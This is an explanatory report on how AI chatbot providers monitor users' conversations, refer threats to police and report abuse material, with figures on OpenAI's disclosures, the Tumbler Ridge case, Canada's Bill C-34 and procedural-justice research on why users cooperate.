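# How misuse monitoring by AI providers affects user trust and the reporting of harms

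## What AI providers monitor and what they need users to tell them

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), check users' conversations for signs of prohibited or dangerous use. Software does most of this misuse monitoring and staff do the rest. It can lead to a closed account or a report to the police. The purpose is to stop harm, such as a planned attack or the sexual exploitation of a child. But a provider can detect only what people type. If people suspect that staff may read their conversations, those planning violence can keep quiet about it, and so can those who are only frightened by their own thoughts and would have accepted help.

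*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. In October 2025, OpenAI gave a rough estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. That was about 1.2 million of some 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should answer such people. That work doesn't help people who don't mention suicidal thoughts or self-harm to ChatGPT.

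Providers monitor the same users they depend on to be open with them. Whether monitoring makes those users less open is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on who sees what information.

### The five stages of monitoring

Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, divide the path of a conversation into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. They use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, under which sharing information breaches privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist, but sending it to the patient's employer would usually break the norms of medical care. Cheon and colleagues therefore ask at each stage who passes what information to whom, and for what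 purpose.

Much of what follows is about OpenAI, because it has published a fuller account of its procedure than the other large US companies. Public documents may differ from what staff do.

In the first stage, the user writes to the model and the company that operates it stores the exchange. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared five services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) and found that their interfaces invite intimacy while their terms reserve broad rights for the provider. The second part of the study explains that the law treats the conversation as an ordinary business record, without the protection that the same words would have in a doctor's consulting room. One exception to the provider's access is a WhatsApp mode that Meta launched in May 2026. Meta cannot read what users write to its AI in this mode, so it cannot intervene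 there either.

Automated systems scan conversations for risk. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching technologies and blocklists among the company's tools. A classifier is a model that scores text for how likely it is to fall into a category of harm. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before giving a verdict, which requires more computing but allows it to use more context. Hash-matching turns a file into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal images, so it cannot detect a newly written threat. Blocklists hold terms, links and other items that the company has already ruled out. When one of these tools finds something, it flags the conversation or the account. OpenAI also looks for patterns across several conversations, since a message can seem harmless until it is read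 alongside earlier ones.

How many people get flagged depends on the threshold the company sets. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that scores requests and responses across 14 categories of harm. It gives a continuous score instead of a yes or no, so a review team can choose a threshold based on how many false alarms it can handle. On the developers' own benchmark, it reached 88.8% for requests on F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations caught. That is a good score, but F1 depends on how common violations are in the test set, and dangerous ones are rare in live traffic. Suppose ten million conversations include a hundred dangerous ones, and a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations. Reviewers would receive about ten thousand harmless conversations and at most a hundred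 dangerous ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the classifier would also miss more of the dangerous conversations.

In the review stage, a person reads what the user wrote. At OpenAI, trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, decide that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case for closer examination. OpenAI says it uses people because automated systems may detect a signal but miss intent or nuance. It also limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality. Companies also have people read chats to improve their models, which is unrelated to misuse. Christakis found that all five services reserve the right to human review and that only Gemini warns users of it in the interface.

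Cheon and colleagues call the fourth stage referral, but it more often consists of a milder action. OpenAI may warn the user. It may also disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, and the user can appeal. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* notes that its European figures count warnings as suspensions of service, so the number of "suspensions" can exceed the number of people who lost access. Most enforcement, including most bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. Where a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, they notify the police and may share all or part of the conversation, together with account information.

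Once OpenAI refers a conversation to the authorities, investigators, prosecutors and courts decide what to do with it, and the company has little say. A message that OpenAI passed on to prevent harm can become evidence for punishing its writer. In one Brazilian case, the conversation went from OpenAI to the FBI and on to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the user, who denies guilt, spent 54 days in custody. Cheon and colleagues argue that using a message to punish its writer needs its own justification, even when the referral was right.

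### Referrals, alerts, government requests and mandatory reports

A conversation, or information about it, can leave the company in several ways that press coverage tends to conflate. They differ in who starts the process and how much choice the company has. The counts in this table come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, except those for referrals, which come from a company post that Rijo (2026) covers in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

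| Kind of disclosure | Who starts it | Who receives it | OpenAI's latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | The company | Police or another state authority | More than 200 (July–September 2026) |
| Alert | The company | A parent, trusted contact or crisis service | None on the transparency page |
| Reply to a government request | The state | The agency that asked | 794 requests received (January–June 2026) |
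| Report of child sexual abuse material | The company, under a legal duty | A national clearing house, which informs police | 126,597 reports (January–June 2026) |

The provider decides whether to make a referral. US law permits but does not require it to disclose a conversation in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Alerts are also voluntary, but they lead mainly towards care, whereas a referral can open a criminal investigation. OpenAI's parental alerts, for example, include only what a parent needs to keep a teenager safe and give no access to the conversation.

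Government agencies that already have a suspicion can also come to the company for data. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), US authorities need at least a subpoena or court order for non-content data, such as a name, an email address or payment details, and a warrant or its equivalent for the conversation itself. In an emergency they can ask without either, and OpenAI decides case by case. Agencies can also have the company preserve a user's data for 90 days, and for another 90 on a further request, so a chat the user has deleted may still be kept. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, a total of 794. The figures for the previous half-year were 224, 75 and 10, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. In that earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response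 to 62 of the 75 content requests and only one of the ten emergency requests.

Child sexual abuse material is a special case because US law requires companies to report apparent material they know of, whether or not anyone is in immediate danger. Reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose staff review them and send them on to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. Its *Report on Child Safety Reporting* gives 75,027 for the same period a year earlier. These figures are not counts of offenders, because the company may file several reports on one user or report the same image each time it turns up, and it sends supplemental reports in the worst cases. OpenAI's reports are also a small share of the total, as the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*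 (2026).

Mandatory reports outnumber government requests by about 160 to one, and they exceed referrals by an even wider margin. A headline that OpenAI "reported more than 126,000 cases to the authorities" would be roughly true, but a person who confides violent thoughts would learn almost nothing from it about their own risk. Comparing referrals with warrants is more informative. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in three months and received 146 content requests in six, which suggests that it now refers users to the authorities on its own initiative more often than the authorities request a conversation. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and one request can cover several accounts. OpenAI also gave no breakdown of the referrals by country or outcome.

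### What providers need from users

Cooperation means voluntary help to an authority, and users give it to AI providers in three forms.

Candid disclosure is the most common and least deliberate way users inform providers. People state their real situation, thoughts or purpose to get a better answer, and the provider learns of any danger as a by-product. Help-seeking is narrower, because the user wants help with a problem of their own, such as suicidal thoughts or an urge to hurt someone. Reports of flaws or misuse are addressed to the company itself, for example by a researcher who has found a way around the safeguards or a user who has come across something another person made or did with the system. OpenAI's European report distinguishes such notices from moderation that the company starts itself. The report covers chats as well as material that outsiders can see, including custom versions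 of ChatGPT that users publish and posts on a developer forum. Only the user and the provider can report a problem in a private chat unless the user shows it to someone else, which is a fair part of the case for scanning.

Monitoring might damage one form of cooperation and not another, because people have different things to lose, although the forms can overlap when a message is both candid and a plea for help. A user who withholds an embarrassing fact may simply dislike the thought of a stranger reading it. A suicidal person may not mind being read but may dread what follows, such as police at the door or a call to a parent. A researcher who gets round a safeguard has reason to fear a ban or a lawsuit, having typed the kind of text that classifiers are built to catch. A safe harbour, meaning a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and follow stated rules, could settle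 the researcher's worry but would not help the other two. The effects could even run in opposite directions, since someone who sees a company act against abusers may confide less in its chatbot and report more. Evidence that people search less for sensitive topics under surveillance therefore bears on candour, but showing that they also stop reporting would take separate evidence.

Candour is also the hardest of the three to measure. A provider can count the reports it receives, but it is harder to count the questions that wary users make vaguer or never ask. Monitoring may not be the reason they hold back. Christakis treats lawsuits and data breaches as routes of exposure alongside the police, and users may be worried about any of these. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI's opponents in a copyright case obtained a Manhattan court order for twenty million ChatGPT conversations. Christakis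 also found that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some people to censor themselves and others to disclose too much under false assumptions. If clearer information made the second group more careful, disclosure would fall, but it would be odd to count all of that as damage.

### Trust and legitimacy

People often explain a loss of cooperation by a loss of trust, but "trust" has more than one meaning. Bruce Schneier's essay *AI and Trust* separates interpersonal trust, which rests on a friend's morals and reputation, from social trust, which rests on laws and technologies that make a service reliable and predictable. Asking a friend to carry a package across town relies on the first kind, while paying the post office to deliver it relies on the second. Schneier thinks people regularly confuse the two because they use one word for both. Chatbots make them easy to confuse because talking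 to one feels like talking to a friend, even though a company with reviewers and a referral policy runs the service.

Trust in a provider is best understood as a social expectation that it will handle what users tell it reliably, competently and as it said it would. Legitimacy is the belief that the provider is entitled to make and enforce rules. Users often have both, but they can have one without the other. A user may accept that OpenAI has the right to ban people who plan attacks, and still not trust its classifiers to tell a novelist from an attacker. Fewer false flags might win that user over, but would do little for someone who expects the system to work exactly as OpenAI describes it and thinks a private company has no right to send conversations to the police.

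## When providers report users to the police

The law in the United States and Canada largely lets AI companies decide when a threatening conversation is serious enough to report to the police. OpenAI has changed its threshold at least once since mid-2025. Before the change, its staff banned a user without telling anyone outside the company, and about eight months later she killed eight people. The company now refers users to the police even if they have said less about what they intend to do than the old threshold required, and some of them will be harmless.

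### How OpenAI's threshold changed

OpenAI's August blog post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and that the team could ban accounts. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company might also refer the case to the police. OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases at the time, out of respect for users' privacy. Al-Sibai reported that the post angered many people.

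Two months before that post, OpenAI's software had flagged the account of a young woman from Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. She had described scenarios of gun violence, and some employees considered alerting the authorities, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On February 10, 2026, the woman, then 18, shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shootings.

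Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Reviewers had considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They decided to ban her but not to refer her to the police, because they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that the threshold for a referral required. A more accurate classifier would have made no difference in June 2025, because the software had already found her and the reviewers had read what she wrote. Detection failed later, when she used a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

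O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The company repeated the new criteria in its April 2026 public notice.

| Date | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, as O'Leary later described it | "credible and imminent planning" | Signs that the user is preparing an attack |
| August 2025, blog post | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | A threat to other people, which OpenAI "may" refer |
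| February 2026, letter to Canada | "potential risk of imminent violence" | A risk, even if the user has not discussed target, means and timing |
| April 2026, public notice | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | The same flexible criteria, with a plain statement that OpenAI notifies the police |

The main change is that staff can now refer a user whose conversations suggest danger even if the user has not discussed whom they would attack, how or when. The risk must still be imminent and credible, and it must concern other people. Keeping the imminence requirement while dropping timing is a little odd, because when a user gives no date, reviewers have to infer urgency from something else, perhaps a recently bought gun or an angrier tone from one week to the next. OpenAI mentions "structured criteria" for judging the level of risk, but its notice does not list them, so users cannot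 tell from it where the new threshold is.

The date when OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring users to police is also unclear. O'Leary wrote on February 26 that the revision had taken place "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when journalists asked for the date. If O'Leary's phrase is accurate, the change came before the killings. But a looser threshold helps with an old case only if somebody reopens it. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account "if it were discovered today". She promised better detection of banned users who return and periodic checks on the software's thresholds. She did not promise the most direct remedy for this failure, which would have been to review conversations that staff had already judged under the stricter criteria.

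Her statement about the banned account also gives some idea of how wide the new criteria are. Public accounts of what the woman typed differ. The Canadian Press mentions only scenarios of gun violence, while Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that she relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. If the Canadian Press description is the fuller one, the criteria now cover conversations that could also come from a crime writer or a teenager with a grim imagination. People remember this conversation because of the shooting eight months later. Whether it was a good warning sign in June 2025 depends on how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody. OpenAI could estimate that from its own records, but outsiders can't.

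### Arrests after messages to chatbots

People who come under suspicion for harmless messages are harder to find than the victims of a missed attack, because a police visit that finds no threat rarely makes the news. The cases that become public involve arrests, and an arrest does not establish whether the person was dangerous.

In early autumn 2026, sheriff's deputies in Bonita Springs, Florida, detained a 30-year-old woman over messages to Claude. According to the arrest report, as summarised in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), she typed on September 26 that she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning she allegedly mentioned getting a new gun and a "last chance". The same report states that Anthropic's software flagged the messages and passed them to human reviewers, who told the police. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that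 sequence. Its stated policy is to give user data to authorities only under valid legal process, except in emergencies involving imminent physical harm or death.

The authorities charged her with making a written threat of violence, which Wilkins, citing the local broadcaster WINK News, describes as a second-degree felony in Florida. In the accounts cited here, no court has yet tested the charge. If the arrest report is right, she named a target, mentioned a weapon and hinted at a time. Even OpenAI's older criteria might have covered such messages, so the case is poor evidence that looser criteria lead to overreach. However, the sheriff said she told his office that she used the chatbot like a "diary". People write things in diaries that they would never say to anyone, and arguably a person who believes nobody is reading has not threatened anybody. Reviewers at an AI company can't easily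 tell a private outburst from a declaration of intent, and they have good reason to act before they are sure.

The lawyer for the Brazilian user who spent 54 days in custody argues that OpenAI handed over only what the user typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The user, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo, allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. He left custody on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach the boy. Rijo relays this account from the Kyrgyz news site open.kg, which took it from the BBC.

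If that is true, it matters a good deal, because the meaning of a user's message can depend on what the chatbot had just asked. The sentence "then he would go for the police" is fiction if the chatbot had asked how a story should continue, but alarming if it had asked about the user's own plans for the weekend. The chatbot's replies would also show whether it had encouraged the farmer. Staff at OpenAI can read both halves of a conversation when they decide on a referral, and the investigators who act on it need both halves too. This doesn't mean that the farmer is innocent. A child may have been in real danger, and the court may still have thought so when it released the father under restrictions.

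Israeli prosecutors indicted a 41-year-old man from Katzrin who had allegedly shared murderous thoughts about his wife with Claude during a dispute over divorce and property, according to Zman Israel's *הצ'אטבוט שלכם הוא בכלל משת"פ של הרגולטור* (2026). The Hebrew commentary attributes the arrest to an AI company's report. As in Brazil, the alleged target was a member of the user's family. The police can warn and protect a specific person, which they can't do when a user is fascinated by massacres in general.

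### What the count of referrals leaves out

In a post of October 30, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 and wrote that referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or outcome and did not separate threats against particular people from broader plots. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria have produced more referrals, and it did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

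To support its claim about 200 referrals, OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence of disrupted plots. One covered the Brazilian case, in which the farmer denies guilt. His 54 days in detention up to August 13 began about June 20, so OpenAI must have passed on his messages before the third quarter, the period its claim covers. The other, from a Florida television station, covered a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. Cyberstalking can be frightening and dangerous, but it is not obviously a violent plot.

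The claim may still be correct. Police often don't disclose attacks they have prevented, and OpenAI may never learn the outcome of many referrals. But judging whether the company acted well requires more than the number of referrals. It requires knowing how many of the people reported turned out to be dangerous and what happened to the rest. OpenAI has promised a regular safety report from early 2027 but has not committed to including either piece of information.

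### A base-rate example

False alarms are a worse problem at the scale of a whole service. Suppose a provider has 1.2 billion weekly users, which is close to OpenAI's own number, and one in a million is dangerous. Suppose also that its software catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- Dangerous users: 1.2 billion ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,200
- Dangerous users with a flag: 90% of 1,200 = 1,080
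- Harmless users with a flag: 0.1% of about 1.2 billion = about 1.2 million

Only about 0.09% of the flags (one in 1,100) are correct. If the provider sent every flag straight to the police, they would receive 1.2 million reports about harmless people, too many for any police force to use, and would still not learn about the 120 dangerous users the software missed.

Referral is possible only with human review, and that review has to be very accurate. If reviewers recognised 90% of the dangerous users who reached them and wrongly passed on 1% of the harmless ones, the police would receive 972 correct reports and about 12,000 mistaken ones, so 7 or 8% of the reports would be right. If reviewers wrongly passed on only 0.1% of the harmless users, the share would rise to about 45%. Even that is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's.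 Both work from the same text, so a dark joke that the software wrongly flags may well mislead a reviewer too. Reviewing 1.2 million flags at five minutes each would also take 100,000 hours, or a week's work for 2,500 full-time reviewers.

Suppose the criteria were loosened so that reviewers no longer looked for a target, means and timing, and they recognised 95% of the dangerous users instead of 90% but wrongly referred 2% of the harmless ones instead of 1%. They would refer 54 more dangerous people and 12,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is justified depends on what happens to the harmless people. If an officer checks a few records and closes the file, 12,000 mistakes might be tolerable for 54 more chances to prevent a killing. If even a small share of those people spend weeks in custody, the looser criteria are much harder to defend.

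OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in three months, far fewer than the 1,200 dangerous users a week in the example. Dangerous users may be much rarer than one in a million, or most of them may type nothing alarming. Staff may also refer only the clearest cases and miss many others. The published count is consistent with all of these explanations, but they have quite different implications for whether the threshold should move again.

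### The case for referral and the case against it

A ban does very little to stop a violent person. It takes away a tool, and the company can no longer see what that person is thinking unless they come back under another name, as the Tumbler Ridge user did. Unlike a company reviewer, the police can find out whether there are guns in the house, whether officers have been there before and what the family has noticed. They can also combine reports from several companies. OpenAI and the gaming platform Roblox each had information about the Tumbler Ridge user that did not amount to a plan by itself. After the killings, Roblox announced that it had removed an account on which she had created a simulation of a massacre in a shopping mall, according to The Canadian Press.

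In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante goes further and argues that the law should require reports. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals have duties to report patients who pose a serious threat. Giansante argues that a company that sets its own threshold for reporting and faces no consequences for a mistake has an incentive to do nothing. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called OpenAI's letter "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge" and drew the same conclusion from it.

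The comparison with banks doesn't entirely support reporting users directly to the police. Canadian banks send their reports to a financial intelligence agency, whose analysts decide what to pass on. Giansante mentions that Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed a similar arrangement in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations before anyone notified the police. That would take the decision away from the company's own staff without sending officers to every flagged user. The comparison with health professionals is weaker, because a therapist who warns the police usually knows the patient, whereas a reviewer has only the text.

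Eby's further claim that the killings could have been prevented goes beyond the evidence. Almost eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and nobody can know what the RCMP would have found in June 2025 or whether it would have had grounds to act. Investigators were also looking into mental health support and access to weapons in the home, so OpenAI's decision not to alert the police was one of several possible failures. Still, a referral would have given the police a chance to intervene, and with eight people dead, the decision not to make one looks like a serious mistake.

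However, a referral can lead to police action against someone who has done nothing except type. Police would normally need a warrant to get the same conversation from OpenAI, and a judge would ask what grounds they had. When the company volunteers the conversation, its own reviewers decide whether the grounds are sufficient, and the user has no chance to explain. As the base-rate example shows, many of the people near the threshold will be harmless. Some are writing fiction or venting after a bad day. Others have unwanted violent thoughts that horrify them, and a visit from armed officers may be especially harmful to someone who was close to asking for help. Referrals may also lead people who plan violence to keep quiet about it.

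These objections are less serious when a user names a person or a building and mentions a weapon. A referral is then easy to justify, because the police have something to check and somebody to protect. The objections are far more serious when staff infer danger from themes and tone, and OpenAI's revised criteria extend referral in that direction. From what is public, the Tumbler Ridge account seems closer to this second kind of case. That makes it a poor model for a general rule, even though most people have it in mind when they ask for one.

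### Whether Canada will require referrals

After OpenAI's letter, Eby called for a national standard that would set the same minimum reporting threshold for every company in Canada. Global News noted at the time that Canada's privacy law does not require private companies to tell the police about illegal or troubling behaviour. In June 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would also regulate large AI chatbots but does not contain the reporting duty Eby wanted.

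The text published by the Parliament of Canada deals with violent users in two main ways. Under section 51, a chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or to kill or seriously injure someone. It must then direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment, but the operator does not have to tell anyone about the user. Section 58 concerns the police, but it only requires operators to disclose information to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. They must disclose the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide whether to notify the police of a risk of death or serious injury. They must also report the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each. The words "if any" mean that a company could comply by saying it has no criteria.

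DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reads the bill the same way. Operators would have to publish their policies and statistics but would not have to report incidents. The statistics would still fill part of the gap in OpenAI's figures, since Canadians could see how many notifications a company made. The circumstances of those notifications would go only to the Commission, because the bill forbids operators to publish them. Section 58 also doesn't require operators to say how many of the reported people turned out to be dangerous, so even the Commission might not learn how often companies are wrong.

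A duty to report could come later without a new act if the government wrote one into the regulations. Section 52 requires operators to take any measures the regulations set out for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The wording seems broad enough to cover a call to the police, although a court might have to decide whether the section allows it.

Opponents think the bill will increase referrals even as it stands. Penalties can reach the greater of 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, and criminal fines can be higher. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an *Epoch Times* opinion piece on the website of a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that unclear duties and large fines give AI companies every incentive to be cautious, and warns of companies acting as intermediaries between users and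 the police. The fines could plausibly make companies more cautious, but whether that would lead to more referrals is less certain than the piece suggests. The bill does not punish a company for failing to make a referral, and a company worried about fines could satisfy section 51 by interrupting more conversations. Public pressure after another case like Tumbler Ridge would probably increase referrals more than section 58 would.

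The bill is still some way from becoming law. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16 (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By December 5 it had one day of public testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The minister in charge, Marc Miller, says he is open to changes, and the government has the majority to decide which ones pass. Reports to the police have not been prominent in the debate. MediaPolicy.ca describes arguments about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate. Geist spoke to the committee about the same subjects and about how much the bill leaves to later regulations (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026).

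In June, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but still considered it less than the province had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Even if Parliament passes the bill quickly, the new regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months or more before it could make rules or give guidance, according to an opposition MP who cited the government's own estimates in the House. DLA Piper expects that some provisions may take years to come into force. Until then, AI companies operating in Canada will continue to choose their own thresholds for reporting users to the police, and they won't have to disclose them.

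## How fair treatment leads people to cooperate with an authority

Users decide how much to tell an AI company without seeing the criteria it uses to report someone to the police. Police forces also depend on what people choose to tell them, because they learn of most crimes when somebody comes forward, and people who distrust them can keep quiet. Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, has spent more than three decades studying why people help the authorities. He thinks they do so mainly because they believe the authorities treat people fairly, and much less because they expect to gain anything.

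### Tyler's theory and the instrumental account

Procedural justice has four elements in Tyler's work. Voice means that people can give their side before the authority decides. Neutrality means that the authority applies the same rules to everyone and bases its decisions on facts. Respect means that it treats people with courtesy and dignity. Trustworthy motives means that people believe the authority cares about their needs and wants to do right by them. A driver stopped for speeding can judge whether the officer listened to his explanation, would have stopped anyone else at that speed, was polite, and seemed to care about safety rather than filling a quota. According to Tyler's theory, the driver's opinion of the police depends more on these judgments than on whether he has to pay a fine.

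Fair treatment makes people more likely to see the police as legitimate. One reason is that people take fair treatment as a sign that society values them. Cherney and Murphy (2016) apply this reasoning to Muslims in Western countries in *Police and Community Cooperation in Counterterrorism*. People who see the police as legitimate are more likely to obey the law (compliance) and to volunteer help (cooperation), even without the threat of punishment. For example, such a person would report a burglary next door without expecting any personal benefit.

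Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq (2010), in *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing*, contrast the view that people help the police because they are treated fairly with an instrumental account, in which people help when they expect to gain more than they lose. They may want a safer street, fear punishment, or hope that the police will intrude less later if they help now. An AI company that believed the instrumental account would publicise the attacks it had helped to stop, as OpenAI did when it wrote that its referrals were disrupting violent plots. If it believed the fair-treatment account instead, it would put more effort into hearing users before banning them and into treating similar cases alike.

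Jason Sunshine and Tyler compared the two accounts in surveys of New Yorkers published in 2003. Murray et al. (2015), in *Evidence Based Policing of UK Muslim Communities*, report that Sunshine and Tyler found legitimacy had the strongest effect on public support for the police, measured by compliance, cooperation and support for giving the police more power. Perceived fairness was the strongest predictor of legitimacy. But these surveys covered ordinary crime across a whole city, and most New Yorkers had no reason to think the police were watching them in particular.

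### Muslims in New York

After the September 2001 attacks, the New York police placed informants in the city's mosques. Between March and June 2009, interviewers for Tyler and his co-authors interviewed a random sample of 300 Muslims in the city by telephone, in English, Arabic, Urdu or Bengali. The response rate was 47%, and about four in five respondents were immigrants.

The researchers measured two kinds of cooperation. For general cooperation, they asked how likely people were to do things like attend an FBI interview voluntarily or help patrol the neighbourhood. For alerting, they described eight situations and asked whether people would report them to the police. 96% said they would probably report a person they overheard deciding to help plant explosives, compared with 86% for someone who visited websites with material supporting al-Qaeda and 48% for someone who left a mosque without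 explanation.

They also separated two kinds of fairness: whether the authorities asked for the community's views when making policy against terrorism, and whether officers used fair procedures and treated people fairly when carrying it out. The table gives some of the results of a regression, which estimates how strongly each answer predicts an outcome when the other answers stay the same. A coefficient of 0.27 means that people one standard deviation higher on that answer scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the outcome. A dagger marks the statistically significant results.

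| Belief or attitude | Legitimacy | General cooperation | Alerting the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers carry out policy fairly | 0.26† | 0.27† | 0.07 |
| Authorities consult the community on policy | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19† |
| Identification with America | 0.16† | 0.12 | 0.28† |
| Preference for order over freedom | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.25† |
| Society discriminates against Muslims | 0.00 | −0.22† | −0.18† |
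| The police are effective | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Terrorism is a serious threat | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| The police use secret surveillance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The results gave the instrumental account little support, since people who took the threat of terrorism seriously, or who thought the police would catch a terrorist in time, were not reliably more willing to help. Fairness was a better predictor, but the kind that mattered depended on the kind of help. Fair conduct by officers predicted general cooperation, while consultation on policy predicted alerting the police. If the same held for AI companies, consulting users on referral rules before adopting them might increase reports of misuse more than writing politer ban notices would. That inference is tentative because it rests on one coefficient, and a second model in the same paper linked both kinds of fairness to alerting.

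Tyler and colleagues call procedural justice the primary factor behind legitimacy and cooperation. That is a fair description of general cooperation, but less so of willingness to alert the police, for which identification with America was the strongest predictor. On their own, the fairness questions accounted for 9% of the variation in willingness to alert the police, compared with 12% for identification with America and 11% for attitudes to authority. All the questions together accounted for less than a quarter of the variation.

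The police could not have changed all of these attitudes by behaving better. People who thought that schools, workplaces or the media treated Muslims unfairly were less willing to help the police, although they didn't see the police as any less legitimate. CREST's *Public Experiences of the UK Counter-Terrorism System*, a summary of research from a British centre that studies security threats, notes that worries about discrimination in society shape how people see counterterrorism policy. An AI company may have the same difficulty with users who resent the industry for other reasons, such as the use of artists' work to train models.

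A higher score for alerting may not always be good. Since 96% of respondents would report the bomb plot, most of the difference between them must come from vaguer situations. If people called the police whenever somebody left a mosque, the police would mostly be investigating innocent people. Fair treatment might increase both useful and useless reports, and the survey can't separate the two.

The survey also cannot establish cause and effect. Fair treatment may make people willing to help, but people who already like the police may also describe them as fair and offer to help them. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and the researchers had no record of whether anyone later called the police, though they cite earlier studies in which intentions correlated with later behaviour. Experiments and records of emergency calls test cause and effect better than any survey of this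 type.

### Secret surveillance

The New York survey is unusually relevant to chatbots because it covered secret surveillance as well as open police work. About half of respondents (51%) thought the police at least sometimes listened to the phone calls or read the emails of people in their community. Similar shares believed that the police used informants and electronic surveillance in mosques, and 60% thought they traced donations to Muslim charities. A combined measure of these four beliefs predicted neither kind of cooperation.

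Background surveillance also had no strong connection with how fair people thought the police were, but harassment and public searches did. People searched at a subway station experience the search and can see who else officers pick, whereas people whose emails the police read may only suspect it. This suggests that visible, humiliating treatment damages cooperation more than background surveillance does, which is fairly reassuring for AI companies, whose software scans conversations without interrupting anyone.

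That result is weak evidence because the survey, with 300 respondents and more than two dozen predictors, could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers also looked at public and secret police activity together, without taking other attitudes into account, and found that people who believed there was more of it were somewhat less supportive and cooperative (a correlation of −0.19). The correlation was −0.26 among people who did not consider terrorism a serious threat and only −0.08 among those who did. The difference could mean that people forgive intrusion when they believe in the danger, but it could also be chance, since each group had at most about 150 people.

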